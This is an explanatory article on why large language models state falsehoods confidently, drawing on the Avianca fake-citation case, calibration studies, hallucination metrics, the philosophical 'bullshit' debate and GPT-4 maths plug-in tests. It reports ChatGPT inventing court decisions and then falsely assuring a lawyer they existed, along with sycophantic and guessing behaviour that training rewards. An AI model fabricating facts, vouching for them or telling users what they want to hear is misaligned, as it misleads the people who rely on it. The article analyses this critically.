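# Confident factual error in large language models and whether it will persist

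## What a confident factual error is and how a model comes to make one

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce false statements, often in the same assured tone. A confident factual error is a false statement about the world that a model presents without any sign of doubt. Researchers usually class it as a "hallucination", a term for any plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model, though some philosophers object to the word.

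One of the best-documented examples comes from a lawsuit in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a brief that cited earlier court decisions in his favor. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling, describes the chat history. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. ChatGPT replied that a bankruptcy filing does pause it, but cited no case. Schwartz then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT generated them.

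Six of the decisions the lawyers later gave the court did not exist. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a citation to a standard series of law reports and a panel of three real judges. The docket number belonged to another case, and the citation led to a decision of a different court. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, largely because they stood by the decisions after Avianca and the court questioned them.

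The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater cite this brief in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), which argues that language models are indifferent to truth. Each invented decision fits the definition above. For example, the statement that a certain court decided a certain case in 2019 was a false claim about the world, and nothing in the wording marked it as doubtful.

### How a model produces text

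A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives life scientists the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word in English. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

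Picking a token by chance, in proportion to the probabilities, is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, and T is the temperature, then the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible years in a citation. At T = 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. A low temperature therefore makes answers more repeatable without making them true. If the most likely year is wrong, a temperature close to zero produces the same wrong year nearly every time.

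The scores come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text carries no labels for true and false, so the model has only examples of fluent language. It can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout the text, but a birthday follows no pattern, so the model can learn it only from passages that mention it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that facts with little repeated support in the training text lead to errors even when that text contains no falsehoods. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often.

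A legal citation mixes the two sorts of material. Its form (two parties, a volume, an abbreviated title, a page, a court, a year) is the same in countless documents, while the numbers for a particular case are an isolated fact. Nobody has traced the computation behind *Varghese*, but the model seems to have learned the form well and very few of the facts. Castel found that the fake opinion cited *Begier v. I.R.S.*, a real Supreme Court decision, under its correct name and citation, but for a point that the decision does not discuss. It also cited *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, which does not exist. Both citations look equally proper because the model wrote them in the same way, one likely token after another. Sharpton and colleagues say that the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content. No separate step looks up or checks the answer unless developers attach a search engine or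 another tool.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is good at continuing a document, but Anthropic notes in its glossary that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training turns them into assistants. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of answers they favored more probable. In another, a program scores the answers. Post-training removes many errors, including popular misconceptions, but it can also favor confident errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models count only correct answers, so a guess can only help. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none.

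Training on human approval also encourages sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. This is relevant to Schwartz's research because he had told ChatGPT which side to argue and then asked for cases on that side. A list of cases would look helpful, even though the truthful reply was that there were none to give.

### What "confidence" refers to

An answer like ChatGPT's can be confident in three senses, which are easy to confuse. The wording may sound certain, the model may have assigned a high probability to its words, or the model may report high confidence when a user asks for it.

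The tone of a model's answer is a matter of style. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. DeepSeek's answer opened with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude's answer named an investment fund whose initials don't match the letters. ChatGPT's answer began with something closer to a hedge, that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. All three answers were wrong, and their phrasing gave readers no good way to tell.

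Readers seem to judge presentation separately from correctness. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people put questions to language models and rate the output on scales from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.09 for presentation that did not mislead. The sessions were designed to provoke hallucinations, and no one checked the answers against the facts, so these ratings measure the participants' impressions, not the models' error rate.

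A model can sound certain even when the probability behind its words is low. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. The real date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many days of the year and that sampling picked a different one each time, yet each reply was a bare date with no qualification. Token probability is also an imperfect guide to truth. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, and a true statement that can be worded in ten ways has its probability split among all ten.

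When a model reports how confident it is, the report is also generated text. ChatGPT produced its assurance about *Varghese* by the same process that produced *Varghese* itself, and a model without tools cannot check either one against a legal database. Asking the model again is therefore a weak test of whether its first answer was correct.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers can measure a model's calibration from its token probabilities or from the percentages it reports, and the two may give different results. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities for the options were well calibrated but became less so after post-training. Later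 models also erred toward overconfidence. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of the previous year, including GPT-5, a set of 4,326 short factual questions under rules equivalent to one point for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one. All four scored below zero, the score for never answering.

Good calibration inside a model does not by itself help the user because, as Müller and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work, internal probabilities do not reach the user unless something puts them into words. A model could correctly give a date a probability of one in 365 and still state the date as fact. Abstaining, which means declining to answer, prevents the error, as does a hedge such as "probably". Abstaining does not require much knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori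 has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

### Claims that contradict a document, and lies

A confident factual error is a false claim about the world. A model makes a different kind of error when its answer contradicts a document it was given. Many researchers call these errors "intrinsic" and errors about the outside world "extrinsic", though usage varies. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a small example of an intrinsic error, in which the answer contradicts a word in the question. DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

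An answer can also follow its source faithfully and be false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, reports that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, repeated an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. That summary would pass a test that compares it with the article. The same test would count a true detail as an error if the article did not contain it. Tests with supplied documents and tests of general knowledge therefore measure different things, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other.

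A lie, on the usual philosophical definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca told one in the Avianca case when he asked the court for more time, saying he was on vacation. He was not, and Castel found that he knew the statement was false when he made it. To call *Varghese* a lie, one would have to show that ChatGPT had a belief about the case and meant to mislead Schwartz about it. A confident factual error requires neither belief nor intent, and one can identify it by comparing the statement with the record.

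### How to count errors

Most of the figures in this field come from question sets in which each response is right, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share wrong is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined.

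| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Share wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 36% | 36/40 = 90% |
| Model B | 45 | 11 | 44 | 45% | 11% | 11/55 = 20% |

Model A gives more correct answers than Model B but has a much higher hallucination rate. When Model A lacks the right answer, it almost always gives a wrong one, while Model B usually declines to answer. Among the questions each model answers, A gets 36 of 96 wrong (38%) and B gets 11 of 56 wrong (20%).

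This definition of the hallucination rate comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The full definition also counts partly correct answers as failures in the denominator. A model that gets 99 questions right and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. For this reason, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who designed the test, also report a score in *AA-Omniscience* that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives Model A 24 points and Model B 34.

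Other publishers use "hallucination rate" for a different fraction. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better. OpenAI gives the hallucination rates as 75% and 26%, which are shares of all questions. By the definition in the table, the rates are 99% and 33%. By late 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4.

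### Tools as a remedy

Given Schwartz's experience, the obvious remedy is to connect the model to a database, a search engine or a calculator. These tools are commonly on by default in the assistants that most researchers now use. Sharpton and colleagues argue that the tools change which failures occur but do not end them, since a model can misread a source it has retrieved. However, their guide is written for users and contains no measurements of this.

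Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that attaching tools to a model does not solve the problem. For mathematics they relied on a single test from the summer of 2023, in which GPT-4 was given 105 original problems in science and mathematics. It could use either Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation and reference data, or Code Interpreter, which let it write and run its own programs. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2025), the revised report on that test, describes how GPT-4 often had trouble putting a problem into a form that drew a useful answer from the tool. Hicks and colleagues considered this unsurprising, because a model writes its query to a tool by the same next-token prediction it uses to write to a person. They describe the gain from the tools as moderate, but Davis and Aaronson called GPT-4 "significantly stronger" with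 either tool and treated the faulty interface as a central challenge for engineers to fix.

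## The philosophical argument that models are indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published *ChatGPT is bullshit* in June 2024. They argue that ChatGPT's statements, both true and false, are bullshit in the technical sense that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word. In their view, the false statements are neither lies nor hallucinations. The paper had passed 400,000 reads by the time Times Higher Education interviewed Hicks and Humphries later that year.

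The argument bears on whether confident errors will last because the authors reason that if a model has no concern for truth, better information will not make it truthful. Other philosophers have since disputed the definition of bullshit, its application to a machine and the conclusions about remedies.

### Frankfurt on liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit*, published as an essay in 1986 and as a short book in 2005, Frankfurt argues that a liar has to pay attention to the truth because he is trying to lead someone away from it. A bullshitter, in this account, has some other purpose, such as making a good impression, and does not care whether what he says is true. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town he is visiting that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He only wants to seem sincere and has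 not asked himself whether the claim is true. It may be true, since bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying because the bullshitter ignores the truth.

In some passages Frankfurt treats bullshit as nothing more than this lack of concern for the truth, but in others he also requires deception. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes one of the latter in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a Language Log post about the Glasgow paper: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The bullshitter hides the fact that he is not trying to report the truth.

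Hicks and colleagues point out that some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no such deception. Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him when she was ill that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was hardly trying to mislead him about how much she knew of run-over dogs. Cigarette advertisements that link smokers with brave cowboys are another case, since nobody expects the advertiser to believe the message. The authors therefore divide bullshit into a general kind and two species:

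- Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit whose speaker intends "to mislead the audience about the utterer's agenda".
- Soft bullshit is bullshit whose speaker has no such intention.

A student who bluffs through a seminar produces hard bullshit, because he wants the teacher to think he has done the reading. Someone who talks for the sake of talking, without caring whether what he says is true, produces soft bullshit. "ChatGPT is bullshit" uses this distinction to make a case about ChatGPT without first settling whether it has a mind.

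### The case for soft bullshit

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to the truth of its output. If it does have intentions, the paper infers them from what its makers built it to do, which is to continue a text in a likely way and so produce writing that passes for a person's. Its aim would then be to convince, and accuracy would matter only so far as it served that aim.

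One objection is that true sentences are often likely ones, since people are right more often than chance and a program that imitates their writing will be too. Hicks and colleagues accept this but reply that it gives the program no intention to convey truths, and that a good human bullshitter also mixes in plenty of truth to be more convincing. On their account, ChatGPT's statement that Paris is the capital of France is soft bullshit just as much as its invention of *Varghese*.

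It is trivially true that ChatGPT has no intention to convey truths, but the same is true of a rock, so this alone doesn't justify calling its output bullshit. "ChatGPT is bullshit" responds that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, produces text itself and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. The label therefore depends on both the missing intention and the resemblance to speech.

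Fisher doubts that a resemblance is enough. On the standard view in the philosophy of language, only something with the right intentions can say anything. Stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" do not greet anybody. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it is not a speaker. The authors' definition of bullshit requires a speaker, so the half of their argument that looked safest is open to objection.

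Fisher solves this by removing mental states from the definition. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts with a statement "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". An engineer can find out whether a system includes a checking procedure, whereas the question of whether ChatGPT cares about truth may have no answer. Ordinary next-token generation includes no such procedure, so Fisher agrees with Hicks and colleagues that a bare language model bullshits by default.

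In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025), a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, thinks this approach leaves out what mattered to Frankfurt. He reads Frankfurt as making a moral point about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth. Without the motive, the concept covers far too much. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are both indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Routledge argues that chatbots have no motive that threatens truth.

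Fisher's definition can handle the case of the actor, since nobody in a theater has asked for facts. But it does not supply a motive, and Routledge has a good point that "bullshit" carries a reproach that makes little sense when aimed at a program. Hicks and colleagues also offer a version of the argument in which the user is the bullshitter. A student who hands in an essay from ChatGPT does not care whether it is true and wants the marker to believe it, so the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". Liberman's phrase for chatbots, "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", seems to express a similar thought. But this version applies only to some users. Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, thought ChatGPT was a search engine and hoped to find real decisions.

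In 2025, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised a different objection, that the account does not distinguish good output from bad. Wyatt illustrates it with two cases in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit because the same kind of process produced them.

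Gunkel and Coghlan would judge the output instead of the process behind it. Wyatt turns this into a definition, under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Such an assertion can even track the truth. In an example Wyatt takes from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer gets sardines in oil. The name didn't help this customer, although a practiced diner could have worked out the contents from it.

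Wyatt accepts that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive, since someone might devise a better account based on process. He proposes that a system is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model does so depends on the task, and finding out requires counting how often it produces bullshit. This definition is better suited to asking how long the problem will last, because it allows for a later model that does not bullshit. On the definition given by Hicks and colleagues, a model would still be bullshitting however much its answers improved.

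### The case for hard bullshit

Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead, and the authors are more tentative about attributing it to ChatGPT. They do not think ChatGPT has intentions in precisely the way people do, but they offer two reasons for ascribing something similar to it.

One argument for attributing intentions to ChatGPT starts from its function. Its primary function, they say, is to imitate human speech, and it acquired this function through training, which they compare to artificial selection. Some philosophers of mind explain the intentions of people and animals by the functions that selection has given them. If that approach is right and extends to software, ChatGPT has something like an intention to pass as an ordinary conversation partner. It would be trying to seem to have an agenda when often it has none.

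The other reason concerns how to predict ChatGPT's behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A person playing against a chess program takes this stance when they assume the program wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues claim that anyone who takes it toward ChatGPT will predict badly if they assume it wants to tell the truth, and better if they assume it wants to pass as a person.

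"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that all this depends on controversial views about the mind. It falls back on the claim that someone involved is trying to deceive the reader about what is going on, and that this is enough to call the output hard bullshit.

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) answer that the definition requires a speaker to have an intention, while Dennett's stance only permits an observer to ascribe one. Dennett meant the stance to work whether or not the system has beliefs and desires, so the stance's success cannot show that ChatGPT intends anything. They add that the fallback shifts from the program's output to its developers' aims, and that there is no evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deceive people about its purpose. Both points seem correct.

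Their objection to soft bullshit, that its definition assumes the speaker has an agenda, is weaker. The definition requires only that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about its agenda, and a program with no agenda cannot have that intention.

The argument from function holds up against these criticisms if one accepts the theory of mind behind it. But it also relies on a factual claim about what developers select for in training, and that claim matters for questions about future errors.

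The journal published a correction to the paper on July 11, 2024. It fixed cross-references between sections, a garbled sentence about databases and some misspelled names, but didn't change the definitions or the arguments.

### The dispute over terminology

Hicks and colleagues want the word "bullshit" to replace three others, including "lie." They reject "lie" because they see strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it is trying to share or hide.

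"Hallucination" suggests a failure of perception. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument published in Scientific American, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth normally perceives the world accurately, but on this occasion something has gone wrong. ChatGPT has no perceptions that could go wrong, and it produces false statements the same way it produces true ones, by predicting tokens.

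The journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. The paper describes this as at best slightly better than "hallucination", because it still borrows from human psychology and suggests that the model fills gaps only when it is wrong.

They think the choice of word matters. People who hear that a chatbot hallucinates may assume it usually perceives the world correctly, and so expect too much of it or become needlessly alarmed. Companies can blame the model instead of taking responsibility for it. Engineers may also try the wrong remedy. If a model is misperceiving its sources, the obvious fix is to connect it to real ones, but the authors say attempts to do this have failed. Hicks told Times Higher Education he hoped the new term would discourage students from relying on ChatGPT.

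Others also object to the word "hallucination" but do not adopt the replacement. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* calls it a lazy and misleading metaphor that slows work on more reliable systems. Furze (2026), in *What are AI hallucinations?*, reports that the linguist Emily Bender and her collaborators prefer "undesirable output". They hold that the difference between a true answer and an invented one exists only for the reader, because the machine does the same thing in both cases.

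Pantsar and Fabry would abandon all the mental metaphors. To them, a metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing by comparing it to a familiar one, and it can fail because the two are too different or because the familiar one is itself unclear. They find that researchers use "confabulation" in too many senses for it to explain anything. If it means only false memories of one's own past, it doesn't fit a chatbot, which has no such memories. "Bullshitting" fails, they say, because a chatbot does not engage in activities as people do. They also worry that some readers will take the metaphors literally. This worry applies equally to Hicks and colleagues, who chose their word partly to stop people from treating chatbots as human, because a bullshitter is a human character too. The abstract of Pantsar and Fabry's later journal version keeps the criticism of "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" but no longer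 mentions confabulation.

The three authors do not seem to have published a full answer to their critics. Two of them, Slater and Humphries, added to their case against the word "hallucination" in a two-page piece, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"* (2025).

Whether writers accept the label "bullshit" is a poor guide to whether they expect the errors to persist. Pantsar and Fabry reject it, yet they think ChatGPT will inevitably make some factual mistakes. They argue that a system that learns general patterns will get things wrong when a fact fits those patterns badly. Fisher accepts a version of the label and thinks there are "decent prospects" for a remedy.

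### What the authors predict about remedies

One of the three remedies Hicks and colleagues discuss is training a model on a reliable database. They argue that this makes the model more likely to produce text resembling the database, and so to reproduce the information in it, but does not guarantee that the model will do so.

Developers could also let the model consult a database, a search engine or a calculator while it answers. The model then turns the user's question into a query, receives the result as more text, and writes a reply based on it. The authors object that the model may send the wrong query or misinterpret the result, because it writes queries using the same prediction process as all its other text. They cite Davis and Aaronson's mathematics test and Lysandrou's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Drug-GPT in healthcare. They conclude that models connected to search engines or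 databases are still "fairly likely to provide fake information" without very specific instructions.

The remaining remedy is to train models to reason step by step, which OpenAI was planning when they wrote. They call this "quite resource-intensive" and see reason to doubt that it will completely solve the problem. They add that the result might be some broader form of AI rather than a large language model.

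These predictions are more cautious than the paper's title might suggest. The paper does not predict that errors will stay as common as they were in 2023. Its claim that step-by-step reasoning will not completely solve the problem holds as long as any errors remain, so even a very large improvement would not refute it. The remark about a broader form of AI makes the prediction even harder to test. If a reasoning model with good tools became highly reliable, a defender could reply that it was no longer the sort of system the paper was about, though that distinction would matter little to someone deciding whether to trust it.

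Fisher is more hopeful about the plug-in that Hicks and colleagues treat as a failure. When a user asks for the distance between two cities, ChatGPT can pass the question to Wolfram Alpha, which calculates the answer from their coordinates. ChatGPT then puts the result in its reply. Fisher says ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting when this happens, though she notes that the exchange between the two programs sometimes fails. She also describes other safeguards. A system could compare its draft with existing texts before the user sees it, then remove doubtful claims or mark them with a "maybe". It could also detect a request for facts and respond with links or passages copied from a source.

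The two sides disagree largely because they count different things as the system. Hicks and colleagues focus on the language model, which writes its queries by prediction, while Fisher considers the whole arrangement, in which a different kind of program supplies the fact. Both describe the plug-in accurately, but neither description implies how often the final answer will be right.

Fisher's own evidence that safeguards can work is slight. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described him falling in at a garden party in the summer of 1992. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that there was no record of the incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds that other users were still getting false stories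 from similar prompts. A model could also learn in training to turn down such requests without checking anything.

Fisher's definition also sets a low standard for when a system stops bullshitting. The system has to make some attempt to verify what it says, but the attempt need not succeed and the sources need not be good. By her account, Google's AI Overview was not bullshitting when it retrieved a claim from an April Fools' article. The claim was still a confident factual error, so a system could stop bullshitting in her sense and keep making such errors.

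### Whether indifference leads to lasting errors

Hicks and colleagues write that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all", and that nobody should be surprised when their statements are false. If this description of the design is correct, nothing in the design guarantees true answers. But to conclude that the models will keep making many errors, one must also assume that a thing can be reliable only if it aims at the truth.

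Many instruments are counterexamples to that premise. Routledge gives the example of a compass, which responds to the Earth's magnetic field rather than to geographic north but still helps people find geographic north. He argues that a language model can track truth in the same indirect way. After the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word, "Juliet", also makes the sentence true.

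A reader commenting on Routledge's article objected that a compass points to the magnetic pole, which is some way from the geographic one, and that it becomes erratic as one gets close. This makes the comparison more useful, because a compass is a good guide only where the directions to the two poles nearly agree. Likewise, the probable continuation is usually true for questions about Shakespeare's plays but can easily be false for the docket number of an obscure lawsuit. A model that tracks truth indirectly could therefore be very reliable on some questions and very unreliable on others.

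Hicks and colleagues allow that ChatGPT may track truth, but only "indirectly, and incidentally". Routledge would agree with "indirectly", but "incidentally" is difficult to defend for models that have gone through post-training. If developers repeatedly adjust a model to make correct answers more probable, its tendency to give them is not incidental. Their Scientific American article describes human trainers as judging whether the output is sensible speech, whereas Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of this stage. Gunkel and Coghlan, in Wyatt's summary, argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

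This is a problem for the argument about function. If selection for humanlike text gives ChatGPT the function of sounding human, then by the same reasoning, selection for correct answers should give it the function of answering correctly. It is hard to see how someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that training selects for answers that a grader accepts, which are not always true. Graders may indeed reward flattery or guessing. But developers can change how they grade, and training can greatly change a model's behavior while the model remains a predictor of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer far more questions. By the reasoning of Hicks and colleagues, both models are equally indifferent to truth.

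The same difficulty arises within a single model. The authors insist that one process produces both ChatGPT's true statements and its false ones. If so, indifference to truth cannot explain why ChatGPT gets one question right and the next one wrong. The explanation has to be something that varies, such as how often the training text repeats a fact or whether a search engine has supplied it. A forecast of future errors has to be based on these factors too.

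The authors also say there is little reason to connect a model's outputs with any internal representation of the world. The good calibration of GPT-4's base model counts against a strong version of this claim. Although it doesn't show that the model cared about being right, it shows that the model's internal probabilities carried information about when its answers were right.

Caring about truth does not guarantee accuracy. Fisher observes that people who sincerely believe what they say are often wrong, and that this does not make them bullshitters. A careful person with bad sources may make more errors than a machine that is indifferent to truth but has good sources.

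The argument is more useful for predicting what errors will look like. A system that has learned to produce convincing text is likely to produce a convincing falsehood when it lacks the relevant fact, unless its training or tools prevent it. Its mistakes will resemble correct answers in form and tone, as *Varghese* did, so a reader will have to check other sources to detect them.

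## Hand-marked tests of science and mathematics problems

The mathematics test that Hicks and colleagues cited was a joint project by two computer scientists with different expectations of language models. Ernest Davis of New York University had often been skeptical of OpenAI's claims, while Scott Aaronson was on leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work at OpenAI. In his August 2023 blog post *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration" and wrote that he and Davis saw the same glass, but that Davis mostly focused on the empty half.

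Between June and August 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 problems they had written and marked every answer by hand. Davis tried a newer model on the same problems in 2024 and three more models on a mostly new set in 2025. Davis and Aaronson published GPT-4's answers as well as its scores, so readers can see where many of the errors came from and how GPT-4 worded them.

### The 2023 problems and scores

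Davis and Aaronson prepared the problems before either of them had used GPT-4 with its plug-ins, the add-ons that connected it to Wolfram Alpha or Code Interpreter. They wrote three sets:

- The 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, by Davis, combine unrelated facts in ways that a student would find tedious. One asks for the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury.
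- The 53 "Calculation-Free" problems, also by Davis, need no real arithmetic. A person with a map and an encyclopedia could do nearly all of them in their head. Some ask for a yes or no, some for a choice from a list, and seven ask GPT-4 to put things in order.
- The 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems, by Aaronson, are ones that somebody might raise out of curiosity, such as how long a person who fell into the black hole at the center of the Milky Way would have before hitting the singularity. (The answer is about a minute.)

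Davis and Aaronson opened a new chat for nearly every problem so that one answer would not affect the next. Near misses could earn part of a point, and they scored the sorting problems by the share of pairs in the right order. The problems and edited outputs are in *"Arbitrary Numerical" Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2024), *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) and *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023).

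| | Arbitrary Numerical (32) | Calculation-Free (53) | Motivated Numerical (20) | All 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | 8.25 | 30.7 | 14.3 | 51% |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 10 | 34.2 | 13.8 | 55% |

The overall percentages overstate how well both systems did, because random guessing on the calculation-free problems would score 22.6 on average. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect paper as 100, the two systems scored about 27 and 38 on that set.

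Davis and Aaronson judged that the systems generally performed at the level of a middling undergraduate, though with different strengths from a student's. The Code Interpreter version correctly calculated the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible, which many good students could not do. But it correctly answered only three of eight questions about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse, and the Wolfram Alpha version answered two. Those questions require only an elementary-school understanding of where the sun, earth and moon are.

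### Two wrong answers in detail

One of Davis's questions is whether Joe could be telling the truth when he says that he and Beth both live 10 miles from Lake Michigan but 100 miles apart. He could, since the lake is about 300 miles long and they might live near different parts of the shore.

Both systems answered "No". The Wolfram Alpha version began, "The scenario Joe describes is not possible." It then treated the lake as a point, with Joe and Beth on a circle of radius 10 miles around it, and concluded that they could live at most 20 miles apart, which would be correct for a point. When Davis asked the same question about Walden Pond, a small pond in Massachusetts, both systems correctly answered "No", and the Wolfram Alpha version gave the same argument. It also answered correctly for the Atlantic, explaining that two places on a long coast can be far apart, but it did not apply this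 idea to the lake.

Aaronson's question about entropy went wrong during the calculation. Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a random quantity is. The question asks for the entropy of a positive integer n that comes up with probability p(n) = 6/(π²n²). By definition this is

H = −Σ p(n) log₂ p(n),

where the sum runs over all positive integers. Because the probabilities add up to 1, one can split the sum into two parts:

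H = −log₂(6/π²) + 2 Σ p(n) log₂ n.

The first part is about 0.718 and the second about 1.645, so the entropy is about 2.36. (Aaronson and Davis give 2.362.)

The Code Interpreter version first used Python to look for an exact formula, which does not exist. It then split the sum as above, made a programming mistake, corrected it, and obtained both numbers. But it left out the minus sign before the first part, so it added −0.718 to 1.645 and reported an entropy of 0.9265.

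The Wolfram Alpha version set up the sum correctly, but Wolfram Alpha returned it unevaluated. GPT-4 then tried to rewrite the sum and made an algebraic error. It ended by suggesting that numerical methods might be necessary but gave no answer, although Wolfram Alpha can do such calculations on request.

Aaronson and Davis wondered whether their wording had been unfair, so they repeated the question and asked for an answer "to 3 digit accuracy". This time the Wolfram Alpha version requested a numerical value and correctly answered 2.36. The Code Interpreter version made a new algebraic mistake and answered that the entropy was infinite.

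### Why the plug-ins did not help more

The plug-ins ran only when GPT-4 called them, and often it did not. It answered the Lake Michigan question without one, and it used neither plug-in on any of the 8 eclipse questions or the 14 questions about satellite orbits. Davis and Aaronson were in effect testing GPT-4 alone on those 22 problems, so the errors there are not evidence about what a tool can do once a model uses it.

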